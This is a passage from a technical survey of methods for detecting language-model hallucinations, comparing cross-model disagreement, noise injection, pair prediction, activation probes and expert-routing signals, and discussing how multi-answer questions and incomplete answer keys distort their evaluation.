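Even among the 5% of answers with the least self-disagreement, wrong answers had a clearly higher cross-model term than right ones. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, using the total raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

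Drawing more samples from the same model helps less than asking other models. For Mistral 7B on TriviaQA, the AUROC of self-disagreement rose from 0.71 with five samples to 0.76 with 20, while a single answer from each of the five models gave 0.87.

The other models don't have to be better than the one under test. On TriviaQA, the comparison still helped when the model under test was Qwen 2.5 32B, which is several times larger than the others. But comparison with weaker models can also make detection worse. On school mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B was the most accurate of the five models, with 69% of its answers correct, and comparing it with the others lowered its AUROC from 0.727 to 0.626. The weaker models probably contradicted many of its correct answers.

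The comparison uses only the text of the answers, so it also works for models whose token probabilities aren't available. The main drawback is having to run several models. On a single graphics processor, one run took 392 seconds with five models and 244 seconds with one, mostly because loading each model takes time. With five processors in parallel, the five-model run took about 78 seconds.

### When models prefer different valid answers

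Hamidieh and colleagues acknowledge the problem shown in the second row of the table of cases. Their cross-model term rises when models don't know the answer, but also when there are many correct answers. Across tasks, the term worked better where the models tended to get the same questions right (a correlation of 0.72). *Uncovering Confident Failures*, an earlier version of the study, likewise reports that the term exposes confident errors especially on tasks with nearly unique correct answers.

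AmbigQA is the study's closest approximation to a test on multi-answer questions. The cross-model term had an average AUROC of 0.52 there, hardly better than guessing, and scored below 0.5 for two of the five models. The total still improved on self-disagreement by 0.037. Much of that gain came from Qwen 2.5 7B, which improved by 0.105, while Llama 3.1 8B fell by 0.011.

With 100 questions per model, differences this small are uncertain. AmbigQA also mixes ambiguous questions with clear ones, and the study doesn't report separate results for each. The improvement could have come entirely from the clear questions, where only one answer is correct.

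Clear requests with several correct answers, such as "Name a desert animal", would be a harder test, and the method may do badly on them. Instruction-tuned models often settle on one answer, and different companies' models may settle on different ones. An ordinary consistency score would then accept each model's answer because that model's own samples agree, but comparing the models could falsely flag it.

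A possible remedy is to prompt the other models to judge whether an answer is correct, instead of comparing it with their own answers. A model that always answers "camel" when prompted for a desert animal may still accept "scorpion" as correct. This would combine the second-turn check with the independence of a different model, but Hamidieh and colleagues didn't test it.

Such a check would not help with errors that all the models share. Companies train their models on much of the same web text, so a popular misconception may well end up in all of them. Hamidieh and colleagues warn that similar training data or designs can make disagreement between models understate their ignorance. The small gain on TruthfulQA fits this, since the benchmark's questions target common web misconceptions. The researchers explain the small gain differently, saying that the questions are open-ended and have many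 valid answers. Either cause would have the same effect on the score, so the experiment can't separate them.

### Adding noise inside one model

Running five models takes a lot of computation, so some researchers create slightly different versions of a single model. In *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection*, Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2025) add random noise to a model's *activations*, the numbers that its layers compute while processing a text. They reason that many slightly different models would fit the training data about equally well. If a small disturbance changes the answer, the data probably didn't determine it.

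For each answer, the detector draws one set of random numbers and adds it to the activations in roughly the top third of the layers. The numbers stay the same throughout the answer, so in effect each answer comes from a slightly different model. The detector then computes the entropy of ten such answers. This noise has to be weak enough not to damage the answers, so the researchers chose its strength for each model on a separate set of questions.

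The noise improved the AUROC for all six models they tested. On school mathematics problems, the gains ranged from 0.02 to 0.07. For Llama 2 7B, the AUROC rose from 0.716 to 0.761, while the share of correct answers hardly changed (from 23.6% to 24.1%). On TriviaQA, the gains ranged from almost nothing to 0.02. Liu and colleagues suggest that the noise has more effect on long chains of reasoning, where its influence can build up at each step.

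They did not test the method on questions with several correct answers. Their third set contained multiple-choice questions about common sense, so every question in the study had a single accepted answer.

There is little reason to expect the method to separate ignorance from variety, because its final score is the entropy of all ten answers together. If the noise makes a well-informed model switch between camel and scorpion more often, the score rises, just as it does when the noise makes a guessing model change its answer. The method draws only one answer from each noisy version. Separating the two would at least require several, to show whether the answers vary within a version or only between versions.

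Noisy versions of a model also share nearly everything it has learned, including its mistakes. Hamidieh and colleagues tried a similar approach, using noisy copies of each model in place of models from other companies. The copies sometimes improved on self-disagreement, but the overall gain was smaller than with other companies' models.

### Small models as stand-ins for an ensemble

Some systems already speed up a large model with *speculative decoding*, in which a small *draft model* proposes the next few tokens and the large model checks them all at once. *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation* (Park, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) uses several draft models to estimate the large model's epistemic uncertainty about each token.

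Their estimate has two parts:

estimate = disagreement among the drafts + KL(average of the drafts‖large model)

The disagreement among the drafts is the mutual information of an ensemble made up of the drafts. The second part measures how far the drafts' average prediction is from the large model's. It is included because small models imitate the large one imperfectly and may all be wrong in the same way. Park and colleagues train each draft on a different part of the data to keep the drafts from becoming too similar.

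The estimate of epistemic uncertainty can be too high when there are several correct answers, as with the request for a winner of the 1995 Nobel Prize in Physics. Suppose one draft always begins with "Martin" and another always begins with "Frederick", while the large model gives each a probability of 0.5. The drafts' average matches the large model, so the second part is zero. But the two drafts never begin with the same name, so the first part is log 2, or 0.69. The estimated epistemic uncertainty is therefore substantial, even though the large model can name both winners.

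The method also assumes that disagreement among small models reflects the large model's epistemic uncertainty. But draft models with three billion parameters may disagree about a fact that the large model has learned.

Park and colleagues used draft models based on Llama 3.2 3B to estimate the uncertainty of Llama 3.1 8B on school mathematics problems. Their estimates had up to 37% less error than those of other methods. However, they measured error against the disagreement among three noisy copies of the large model, an estimate that takes more compute. The result shows how well the drafts match that estimate, but not whether the estimate tracks ignorance.

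Park and colleagues also report that their method, which needs very little extra computation, detects hallucinations about as well as one that perturbs the large model's parameters and runs it repeatedly. These results, too, come from mathematics problems with one correct answer each, so they don't show how the method would handle questions with several correct answers.

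## Training models to report ignorance and reading it from their internal states

Iterative prompting often fails because ordinary training doesn't teach a model to follow a suggested answer only when it doesn't know the answer itself. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) changes the training to teach this. The paper compares the model to a student who can look at someone else's answers. Looking doesn't help a student who knows the material, so how much it helps is a measure of the student's ignorance.

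### Predicting one answer from another

Johnson and colleagues' method, *pair prediction*, needs two independent answers to every training question, such as labels from two people who didn't consult each other. The model learns to predict the first answer from the question alone, and the second from the question and the first answer. Copying the first answer lowers the training loss when the two answers tend to match and raises it when they don't. They call this use of the first answer "cheating".

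Suppose the question is how a coin will land, and the two answers are two tosses of the same coin. If the model recognises the coin as fair, it gives heads a probability of 0.5 on the first toss, and still 0.5 on the second when given that the first landed heads.

Now suppose the model can tell only that the coin came from a bag in which half the coins land heads 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. The probability of heads on the first toss is again 0.5. But the probability of two heads is 0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.41, so after one head the probability of another is 0.41/0.5 = 0.82.

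Johnson and colleagues turn this increase into two scores. Let p be the probability of an answer on its own, and let r be its probability as the second answer when the first answer was the same. Then

variance = p × (r − p)

confidence = p / r

The scores also separate the two questions about the English Civil War. Two well-informed people may give different answers when asked to name one of the main factions, so neither answer helps predict the other. Both will say Royalists when asked which side fought for Charles I, so either answer predicts the other.

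| | p | r | Variance | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin: heads | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |
| Coin from the mixed bag: heads | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.61 |
| One of the two factions: Royalists | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |
| Which side fought for Charles I, from a model that is guessing: Royalists | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The entropy is 0.69 nats in every row. Once the model is trained, the detector doesn't need a second person. It computes the probability of the model's answer twice, the second time with a copy of that answer in the first position.

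### Second-order calibration and its guarantees

A forecast of 50% is *calibrated* in the ordinary sense if half the coins that receive it land heads. The forecasts for the fair coin and for the mixed bag both pass this test. *Second-order calibration* also requires the model to report the variance of the true probabilities among the inputs it can't tell apart. This variance is zero for the fair coins and 0.4², or 0.16, for the bag, because every coin in the bag has a true probability 0.4 away from the forecast.

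The paper's central theorem is that a model calibrated at predicting pairs of answers is also second-order calibrated about single answers, and that the two kinds of predictor correspond one to one. Developers can therefore keep the standard training loss and change only the data.

For a calibrated model, the variance equals the average squared gap between the model's probability and the true one. So if the model gives many coins a 50% chance of heads with a variance of at most 0.0005, at least 95% of those coins have a true probability of heads between 40% and 60%.

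The second guarantee concerns *statistical hallucinations*, which are answers that the real source of answers would never give. Among answers with confidence c, at most a fraction 1 − c are statistical hallucinations. If a system answered only when its confidence was at least 0.95, at most 5% of its answers would be statistical hallucinations.

To see why, let P be the true probability of an answer, which varies among the questions the model can't tell apart. Then p is the average of P, and r is the average of P² divided by the average of P, so

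confidence = (average of P)² / (average of P²)

If P is zero for a share h of the questions, this ratio can't exceed 1 − h. It equals 1 − h when P is the same for all the other questions, as in the Charles I example, where h is 0.5.

The guarantee limits missed hallucinations but not false flags. Heads has a confidence of only 0.61 for a coin from the mixed bag, although every coin in the bag can land heads. Similarly, a model may have learned that camels and scorpions both live in deserts but not which one people usually name. Seeing one person's answer then helps the model predict the next, so the confidence of a correct answer falls. The KL divergence from Wikipedia counts has a similar weakness.

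Its standard of truth also depends entirely on the people who supply the answers, so a popular misconception that they sometimes repeat does not count as a statistical hallucination.

Both guarantees assume that the model is calibrated on pairs, which is hard to confirm for free text. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) explains why this is hard for ordinary calibration. The improvement in predictions from correcting the model's probabilities is only a lower bound on the calibration error, so a small improvement doesn't show that the remaining error is small. For yes-or-no questions, Johnson and colleagues avoid the assumption by using a separate set of paired answers to widen the margin of error until it is reliable.

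### Images, digits of pi and a frozen lake

The most precise test used CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs in which more than 50 people assigned each image to one of ten categories. These labels give a good estimate of the true probabilities, so the researchers could compare each method's reported variance with its actual squared error. They also made a harder version with extra categories and scrambled image centres.

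| Method | Reported variance | Actual error | Reported variance, harder version | Actual error, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair prediction | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Evidential deep learning | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.031 | 0.418 |

(The first row is the better of two versions. Evidential deep learning trains one network to output a distribution over possible distributions.)

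The ensemble's error nearly tripled on the harder images, but its members agreed as closely as before. Pair prediction detected the change and matched the ensemble's 94.9% accuracy at naming the main category.

For a test on text, Johnson and colleagues trained a language model with 19 million parameters to make true statements about individual digits of pi. Early digits appeared more often in training, so the model learned those and had to guess at later ones. Each digit allows several correct replies, such as its name, its spelling or whether it is even.

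For digit 2,506, which the model had not learned, "Sure, that's six" received a confidence of 0.25 and "That's an even number" received 0.53. A blind guess would be right about a tenth of the time for the digit and half the time for evenness, so 0.53 is about right and 0.25 is somewhat high. Over the first 3,000 digits, the share of false statements usually stayed within the theoretical limit. Filtering by this confidence let the model give more answers at a lower error rate than filtering by probability or by the size of the meaning class.

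However, the model was not perfectly calibrated. Some confidences were above 1, which the theory rules out, and a few malformed answers had confidences of about 10,000 or more. The researchers therefore rejected answers whose confidence was far from 1 in either direction.

In the last experiment, a model with 85 million parameters imitated experts crossing a frozen lake. The experts always knew which patch of ice was unsafe, but the model could see it only half the time. When the patch was hidden, the system assigned low confidence to paths across the lake and went around.

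### Why ordinary text doesn't supply pairs

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) uses X-rays to show why one answer per question is too few to tell ambiguity from a model's ignorance. Suppose a model gives each scan in a large group a 50% chance of needing a cast. Every scan may be ambiguous, or half may clearly need a cast and half clearly not, with the model unable to tell which. With one doctor's label per scan, half the labels are "yes" in both cases. With two independent labels per scan, the doctors disagree on half the scans in the first case and on none in the second.

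Most text used to train language models resembles the first kind of data. A long passage usually appears once, with one continuation. If a hundred questions each have one recorded answer, the data don't show which ones someone else would have answered differently.

Popular questions have many answers on the web, but websites copy from each other. If two sites took "camel" from the same list of desert animals, their answers would match even though many other answers are correct. A model trained on such pairs of answers would learn to copy the first answer, and its confidence in "camel" would fall without justification.

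Johnson and colleagues suggest collecting paired answers for fine-tuning, a shorter stage of training that needs much less data. Ahdritz and colleagues point out that when a smaller model is learning to imitate a large one, the large model can generate as many answers as necessary. The smaller model's score would then measure how far it is from the large model, including the large model's mistakes.

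### More than two answers per question

Pairs determine the average and variance of the true probabilities, but not their whole distribution. Suppose a second bag contains 32% coins that always land heads, 32% that always land tails and 36% that are fair. The chance of two heads is 0.32 + 0.36 × 0.25, or 0.41, the same as for the first bag. Every result of two or three tosses also has the same probability for both bags. The bags first differ at four tosses, when the chance of four heads is 0.33 for the first bag and 0.34 for the second.

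Heads is possible for every coin in the first bag but impossible for 32% of the coins in the second. This difference matters for hallucinations, but pair prediction gives heads a confidence of 0.61 in both bags.

*Higher-order calibration* is a stricter requirement. The model predicts a mixture of distributions, such as "half these coins land heads 90% of the time and half 10%", and this must match the mixture of true distributions across the inputs that receive the prediction. Ahdritz and colleagues prove that if it does, the usual formula for splitting entropy gives two meaningful quantities. The average entropy of the distributions in the mixture equals the average true aleatoric uncertainty of those inputs, and the remainder measures how much their true distributions differ. The same formula gave misleading results for ensembles, but it is reliable here because the model must match the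 variety found in real answers.

The guarantee holds for groups of inputs, so it can't be used to tell how ambiguous any one input is. A model can approach higher-order calibration by learning from k independent answers to each question, and pair prediction is the case where k is 2. Two answers per question are enough to estimate some measures of uncertainty, but estimating entropy takes more. For example, the average entropy of a coin is 0.33 nats in the first bag and 0.25 in the second, but this difference can't be detected from pairs of flips.

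The paper gives a formula for how many examples are sufficient for each group of inputs the model can't tell apart. This number can grow very quickly with the number of possible answers and the number of answers per example. For an error of at most 0.1 with 95% certainty, the formula gives about 1,000 examples for yes-or-no questions when each example has two answers. With ten possible answers, it gives about 8,200 examples with two answers each, or nearly 13 million with ten answers each. Questions in ordinary language have far more than ten possible answers.

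This bound is conservative, and the method worked with much less data in practice. The researchers trained an image classifier on single labels, then adjusted it using 5,000 CIFAR-10H images with multiple labels each. Its estimates of aleatoric uncertainty improved as they used more labels per image, with a clear gain beyond two. The images with the largest share of epistemic uncertainty mostly showed objects from odd angles or very close up, but people recognised them easily. Those with the largest share of aleatoric uncertainty were mostly poor-quality pictures that people disagreed about.

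Two later papers extend these ideas. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) applies pair prediction to numerical answers and uses the correlation between the two predicted numbers as the measure of ignorance. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) defines *epistemic calibration* for models that predict a mixture for a yes-or-no question. Among inputs with the same predicted mixture, the share of "yes" answers must equal the mixture's average. One answer per input is enough to check this, but the condition is too weak to verify the ignorance a model reports. A model that described every fair coin as equally likely to be certain heads or certain tails would pass, because half the coins would land heads.

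### Separate outputs for ignorance and ambiguity

In *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models*, Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues (2026) train one part of a network to predict ambiguity and another to predict error. The target for ambiguity is the entropy of people's labels, so if three of five people call a phrase positive and two call it unclear, the target is 0.67. The two parts share no trainable parameters. Neither output depends only on the answer distribution, so the impossibility proof by Tomov and colleagues doesn't apply.

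One of the study's test sets is the version of MAQA with answer frequencies from Wikipedia. During training, the correlation between the two outputs fell to about zero, while it stayed above 0.7 for standard methods. Two columns of random numbers would also have a low correlation, so this result alone doesn't show that the outputs measure anything useful. Mukherjee and colleagues recognise this, and they report that the ambiguity output followed the spread of people's labels or of the answers in the corpus.

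The error output is a more doubtful measure of ignorance, because its target is the gap between a predicted probability and a single yes-or-no label. If 60% of people would apply a label and the model predicts 0.6, it has nothing left to learn, but the gap is still 0.4 when the label is yes and 0.6 when it is no. Legitimate disagreement can therefore raise the error output.

### Using a larger model as the answer key

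Another approach leaves the model unchanged and trains a small classifier, called a *probe*, to find signs of ignorance in the model's activations. Training a probe requires labeled examples, and ordinary text doesn't come with labels for ignorance.

Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, get the labels from a larger model. They start with tokens that a small model finds hard to predict. If the larger model is nearly certain of the next token, they treat the token as knowable and the small model's uncertainty as epistemic. If the larger model is also uncertain, they treat the small model's uncertainty as roughly aleatoric. In their example, "Vänern is the largest lake in" has essentially one continuation, while "Vänern is" has many.

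The main experiment used tokens for which the small model's entropy was between 2 and 3 bits, about as uncertain as a choice among four to eight equally likely tokens. The larger model's entropy was either close to zero or in the same range. A linear probe then had to predict which, using only the small model's activations. The researchers balanced the two groups and the tokens that came just before, so that the probe couldn't succeed merely by learning that almost anything can follow a full stop. They trained the probes on Wikipedia articles that were not in the models' training data, then also tested them on other kinds of text. The AUROCs were:

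| Small and larger model | Wikipedia, entropy alone | Wikipedia, probe | Code, probe | European Parliament, probe | Stack Exchange, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B and 30B | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| LLaMA 7B and 65B | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Pythia 1.4B and 12B | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

The activations evidently contain information that the small model's entropy lacks, and much of it carries over from encyclopedia articles to program code and parliamentary debates. The task was easier than real use, though, because it left out tokens for which the larger model was moderately uncertain. Including them reduced the accuracy for LLaMA 7B and 65B from 85% to about 75%. In text with its natural mix of tokens, the method tends to be right when it labels a token knowable, but it misses many knowable tokens.

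### Is a larger model a fair stand-in?

The larger model may not know the answer either. If neither model has learned an obscure person's date of birth, both are uncertain, and the date is wrongly labelled unknowable. This error is especially harmful for hallucination detection because rare facts are among those a model is most likely to invent.

Mistakes also occur in the other direction. A larger model may have memorised a passage that could reasonably have continued in many ways, and its certainty then makes the next word look like a fact. Similarly, if an instruction-tuned larger model always answered "camel" when asked for a desert animal, the small model's varied answers would be counted as ignorance, even though many answers are correct.

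Ahdritz and colleagues found little difference between the 30B and 65B models as sources of labels. The 30B model may already have known enough to provide them, or the two models may share many gaps in knowledge because they have the same architecture and much of the same training data.

A better answer key would come from questions whose number of correct answers is known. The researchers tried to build one from Wikidata, a public database of facts, by asking about the same kind of fact in both directions. For example, one question asks which country Stockholm is in, and the reverse asks for something located in Sweden, which has at least five correct answers. They could not write enough varied prompts or get the models to respond as expected, so they have no result for the comparison that matters most here, between questions with one correct answer and questions with several.

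The high scores in the table are compatible with the near-chance results Tomov and colleagues found when they tested probes on multi-answer questions, because the targets differ. Predicting that a larger model would be uncertain about the next token means detecting that many continuations are possible. It doesn't show whether the small model's own continuations are correct or in the right proportions.

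### The in-context test

Ahdritz and colleagues also tried a method without probes, the *in-context learning test*. The detector appends one of the small model's most likely next tokens to the text, inserts a marker that separates documents, adds the original text again and measures the entropy of the next token. It repeats this for several candidate tokens and keeps the lowest entropy. A low value means that at least one candidate made the model much more certain, which should happen mainly when the model is ignorant.

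The researchers first checked the idea on an artificial task with a model of about 100 million parameters. Each question was a string of bits, and each answer was a single bit. For questions starting with 0, they drew each answer at random once and kept it fixed. For questions starting with 1, they drew a new answer every time. In some training prompts, the same question appeared earlier with its answer.

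In the examples shown, the model at first gave the two possible answers roughly equal probability for both kinds of question. When the prompt included an earlier copy of the question with an answer, the model moved towards that answer for the fixed question, even if it was wrong, but did not change its prediction for the resampled one. An ideal predictor that hadn't memorised the fixed answer would raise the probability of the supplied answer from 0.5 to 1 for the fixed question and keep it at 0.5 for the resampled one.

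The repeated questions make this a small version of pair prediction. Each repetition gives the model two answers to the same question, so it can learn when the first helps predict the second. Models learn this much less systematically from ordinary text, which probably explains why the test was weaker on real models.

With LLaMA 7B as the small model, the method's AUROC was between 0.68 and 0.71, compared with 0.52 to 0.56 for entropy alone. With LLaMA 30B it was only 0.61. On three Pythia models it was 0.53 or 0.54, no better than entropy. Removing the separator lowered the AUROC in one comparison from 0.68 to 0.56, possibly because the model then treats the repetition as a pattern to continue instead of as evidence from another document.

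### What later probes have found

The method of comparing a small model with a larger one needs tokens for which the small model has high entropy, which Ahdritz and colleagues set at 2 to 3 bits. Such tokens may be rare in short answers from newer models. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) found that the average token entropy was below 0.01 bits in 32 of 35 combinations of model and dataset, whether or not the answers were correct.

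Activations may also reveal a model's confidence better than its correctness. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), probes of Gemma 3 27B on multiple-choice questions explained 58% of the variation in a calibrated measure of the model's confidence, but predicted whether its answer was right with an AUROC of only 0.59. The confidence measure itself scored slightly higher, at 0.62, so a detector that can already compute it gains little from the probes.

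Multiple-choice tests also leave out the main difficulty, which is that several answers can be correct. *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* (2025) uses them to separate uncertainty about facts from the variety of possible meanings and continuations. Its results therefore don't show how a probe would treat two different correct answers.

A probe trained on whether answers are right doesn't need a reference distribution. If the training set includes multi-answer questions and accepts every valid answer, "camel" and "scorpion" both count as correct, however often the model gives each. The probe needs enough wrong answers to learn from, but strong models rarely give them on easy questions. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) addresses this by altering a model to make it uncertain about easy questions, training a probe on the altered model's activations, and then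 applying the probe to the original model on hard questions. This method depends on artificial uncertainty resembling real uncertainty in the model's activations.

### Signals from expert routing

Many recent open-weight models are *mixtures of experts*. In each layer, a router chooses a few of many small networks, called experts, to process each token. *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* (Fonseca, Rodrigues and Romano, 2026) uses these choices to detect hallucinations. Its detector measures how uncertain the router's choices are, how similar the chosen experts' outputs are and how evenly the model uses its experts over an answer. A small classifier combines these signals with others from the attention weights and activations.

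The classifier scores every token, and the highest token score becomes the answer's score. Across five datasets and two models, the AUROC reached 0.91 for whole answers and 0.76 for individual tokens. The method needs no extra samples, so correct answers don't lower each other's scores.

It is less clear whether the signals measure ignorance. Fonseca and colleagues liken disagreement between experts to disagreement in an ensemble, and cite evidence from image models that routing reflects epistemic uncertainty. But each member of an ensemble makes a complete prediction, whereas each expert contributes only part of one, so two experts may produce very different outputs because they have different functions.

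The training labels could also cause false flags on multi-answer questions. For each question, the model answers once with a reference text and once without. Another model, GLM-5.1, compares both answers with that text and marks parts of them as hallucinated. If the reference for "Name a desert animal" mentions only camels, GLM-5.1 may mark "scorpion" as unsupported, and the classifier would learn to flag a correct answer. The classifier might also learn to detect whether the model had a reference text, since answers written without one are more likely to contain hallucinations.

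## Testing a detector when several answers are right

A detector trained on a reference that mentions only camels can learn to flag "scorpion", and a test that uses the same reference can hide this mistake. Most tests grade answers against an *answer key*, a list of the correct answers to each question. If a correct answer is missing from the key, the test counts it as a hallucination, so the detector is marked right for flagging it and wrong for accepting it.

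Suppose a model gives five correct answers and one wrong one to requests like "Name a desert animal." The correct answers have uncertainty scores of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9, and the wrong one has 0.6. The wrong answer scores higher than three of the five correct ones, so the AUROC is 0.60. Two gaps in the key can change this completely:

| Correct answers missing from the key | AUROC |
|---|---|
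| None | 0.60 |
| Those with scores of 0.8 and 0.9 | 1.00 |
| Those with scores of 0.2 and 0.3 | 0.11 |

In the second row, the detector's two worst false flags look like successes. This kind of gap in the answer key is probably the more common one for detectors that compare samples, because rare correct answers are more likely to be missing from a key and a model is less likely to repeat them.

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) prove in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that the effect of grading errors depends on whether they are related to the uncertainty score. Unrelated errors add noise and at worst pull the AUROC towards 0.5, without favouring any detector. Related errors, such as those caused by an answer key that lacks the rare answers, can make a detector look better or worse than it is.

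### Several answers in standard question sets

Natural Questions normally comes with one answer per question. For *AmbigQA*, Min, Michael and colleagues (2020) paid crowd workers to search Wikipedia for every plausible answer to 14,042 of these questions. When workers found several answers, they rewrote the question once for each, changing as little as possible. One question is which season of *Grey's Anatomy* Meredith and Derek get married in. The answer is season 5 if an informal wedding counts and season 7 if only a legal one does.

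For the development and test sets, two workers did this separately, and a third checked and combined their answers unless they already matched. For the training set, the researchers used one worker per question and no check. The questions had this many answers:

| Set | Questions | One | Two | Three | Four or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 10,036 | 53% | 24% | 14% | 10% |
| Development | 2,002 | 49% | 23% | 14% | 13% |
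| Test | 2,004 | 44% | 24% | 16% | 16% |

More than half of the development and test questions therefore have several answers. The test figure is higher partly because that set contains extra difficult questions. The training figure is probably lower because single workers missed some answers. Even the checked lists may be incomplete. When two workers answered the same question separately, their lists overlapped by only 61% on average (measured by F1, which combines precision and recall).

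Most of these questions seem to be underspecified rather than to have several correct answers. In a sample of 100, the most common problems were that it was unclear which event (39%), which property (27%) or which person or thing (23%) the question referred to.

TriviaQA should have fewer unclear questions because quiz writers try to include enough detail to single out one answer. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle used a language model to label 1,000 of its questions and found 15.9% underspecified (*Who is the richest club in the championship?*, 2026). One question, about who wrote the music known as "The Wedding March" or "Here Comes the Bride", covers two different pieces, the first by Mendelssohn and the second by Wagner. The answer key accepts only Mendelssohn, so Gemini 2.5 Flash's answer, Wagner, counted as an error.

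The 15.9% is a rough estimate, because the labelling model agreed with an expert on only 77% of 150 test questions. If the model mislabelled 23% of clear TriviaQA questions as underspecified, the estimate would be about 23% even if every question were clear. The model must therefore make this mistake less often on TriviaQA, but the study doesn't measure how often.

Staliūnaitė and colleagues labelled TriviaQA by the same procedure and also say that about 16% of the questions are ambiguous. But in their results, Qwen3 14B was right on 75.9% of the questions labelled clear, 67.5% of those labelled ambiguous and 71.9% overall, which is possible only if about 48% were labelled ambiguous.

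### Detecting and rewriting underspecified questions

The classifier that Huang and colleagues used is Qwen3-4B, a small model that reasons before answering. The prompt tells it to act as an expert analyst, explain its reasoning and label each question "fully specified" or "underspecified". The researchers chose it from ten models by comparing their labels on the 150 expert-checked questions and 855 others from existing datasets. They distinguish four causes of underspecification:

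- The question lacks a necessary part, as in "What's the capital?"
- A word or name has several possible meanings. "The Giants" could be a football team or a baseball team.
- The perspective or level of detail is open. The First World War may have "broken out" in a political or a military sense.
- The standard is open, as in a request for the "best" smartwatches.

A second model then rewrites each underspecified question. It receives the original question, the classifier's reasoning and the answer from the dataset, and it must add the missing context without changing the intent. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash each rewrote the questions, then answered the other's versions.

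After the questions were rewritten to be clearer, the overlap between GPT-4o's answers and the answer key rose from 37% to 57% on Natural Questions and from 76% to 84% on TriviaQA. Gemini's overlap on TriviaQA fell from 76% to 74%. Huang and colleagues treat the gains as an upper limit because the rewriter saw the answers and could have added clues that made the questions easier as well as clearer. They found that the rewritten questions shared few words with the answers, but a clue can help without using any words from the answer.

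Rewriting questions to leave no dispute about the listed answer is useful for a test of single-answer questions, but it could ruin a multi-answer question by ruling out the other correct answers. If the key listed only "camel", for example, "Name a desert animal" might become "Name a desert animal with a hump".

### Asking for one answer or for all

The designer of a multi-answer test must choose whether to ask the model for one valid answer or all of them. Asking for one tests whether the detector flags legitimate variety, much of which disappears when the model is asked for every answer, as in the tests by Yang and colleagues.

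A model may give several answers when asked for one. The judge in *Why Don't You Know?* accepts such a response only if every item is in the answer key, but doesn't require the response to include every answer in the key. This is a sensible rule for detecting hallucinations, because one invented item makes the response partly false.

If the test asks for all answers, it should score truth and completeness separately. Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *A²Search*, combine precision, the share of the model's answers that are correct, with recall, the share of the correct answers that it gives:

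F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a question has four correct answers. A model that gives two of them and invents a third has a precision of 2/3, a recall of 1/2 and an F1 of 0.57. A model that gives just one correct answer has an F1 of 0.40. F1 therefore ranks a response with an invented answer above one that is entirely true, which is reasonable for a search system that should find everything but not for detecting hallucinations.

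### Listing the answers or judging each one

A complete answer key is realistic only for questions with a limited set of answers. Wang and colleagues therefore chose such topics for MACE and had ten experts correct and complete the entries. They avoided requests like "Tell me a great scientist in 2025" because nobody could list every acceptable answer. For the same reason, *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) excludes clear but open-ended questions when scoring response quality. A test that includes such questions needs a person or model to check each answer against evidence.

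Zhang and colleagues automated such a check to find valid answers that existing keys lack. Five models that could search Wikipedia each answered 49,938 questions 16 times. The researchers removed answers that matched the key, along with all answers from any model that never found the key's answer to that question. Four other models then checked whether the search results supported each remaining answer, and the researchers kept an answer if at least three agreed that they did. Human checkers confirmed 96% of a sample of 100.

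This produced extra answers for 27.6% of the training questions from MuSiQue, where each question requires combining several facts, and 19.3% of those from Natural Questions. One question is what the main male hormone is derived from. The listed answer is cholesterol, from which the body makes all steroid hormones, but androstenedione, the immediate precursor of testosterone, is also defensible.

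The extra answers are usually right, but the lists are probably still incomplete. AmbigQA's workers found several answers to 47% of their training questions, which also came from Natural Questions. The two projects used different samples and standards, but the difference is large. The automated method can't find an answer that none of its five search models proposes.

### Varying only the number of answers

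A test that compares single-answer and multi-answer questions should keep their topic, wording and answer length as similar as possible, as MACE and the matched question sets in *Why Don't You Know?* do. Otherwise a detector may do worse on the multi-answer questions just because they are about more obscure subjects.

Answer length can affect both the detector and the grade. A detector based on the probability of a whole answer tends to rate long answers as uncertain, and some automatic graders that count shared words also give long answers lower grades. Santilli and colleagues found that answer length alone was a competitive uncertainty score under such graders, but ranked last when a language model did the grading.

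The test should also mix question types, in proportions taken from real use where possible, and apply the same threshold to all of them, because a deployed detector isn't given the number of correct answers to a question. Any underspecified questions need their own grading rule that gives credit for asking the user what they meant.

### When a model does the grading

Grading thousands of answers by hand is expensive, so researchers usually use software. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text. Of these, 61 used a program or language model to grade answers, and only 14 of the 61 compared its grades with human ones.

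The researchers then had people grade 100 answers from each of four models on each of three sets of questions. On ambiguous AmbigQA questions answered by Llama 3.1 8B, human grades gave P(True) the highest AUROC of seven detectors and entropy over exact wordings the lowest. Automatic graders changed these results. The table groups them by how well they recognised correct answers (an F1 above 0.7, between 0.3 and 0.7, or below 0.3):

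| Grader | AUROC of P(True) | AUROC of entropy over wordings |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| Good automatic graders, on average | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| Medium | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Bad | 0.42 | 0.62 |

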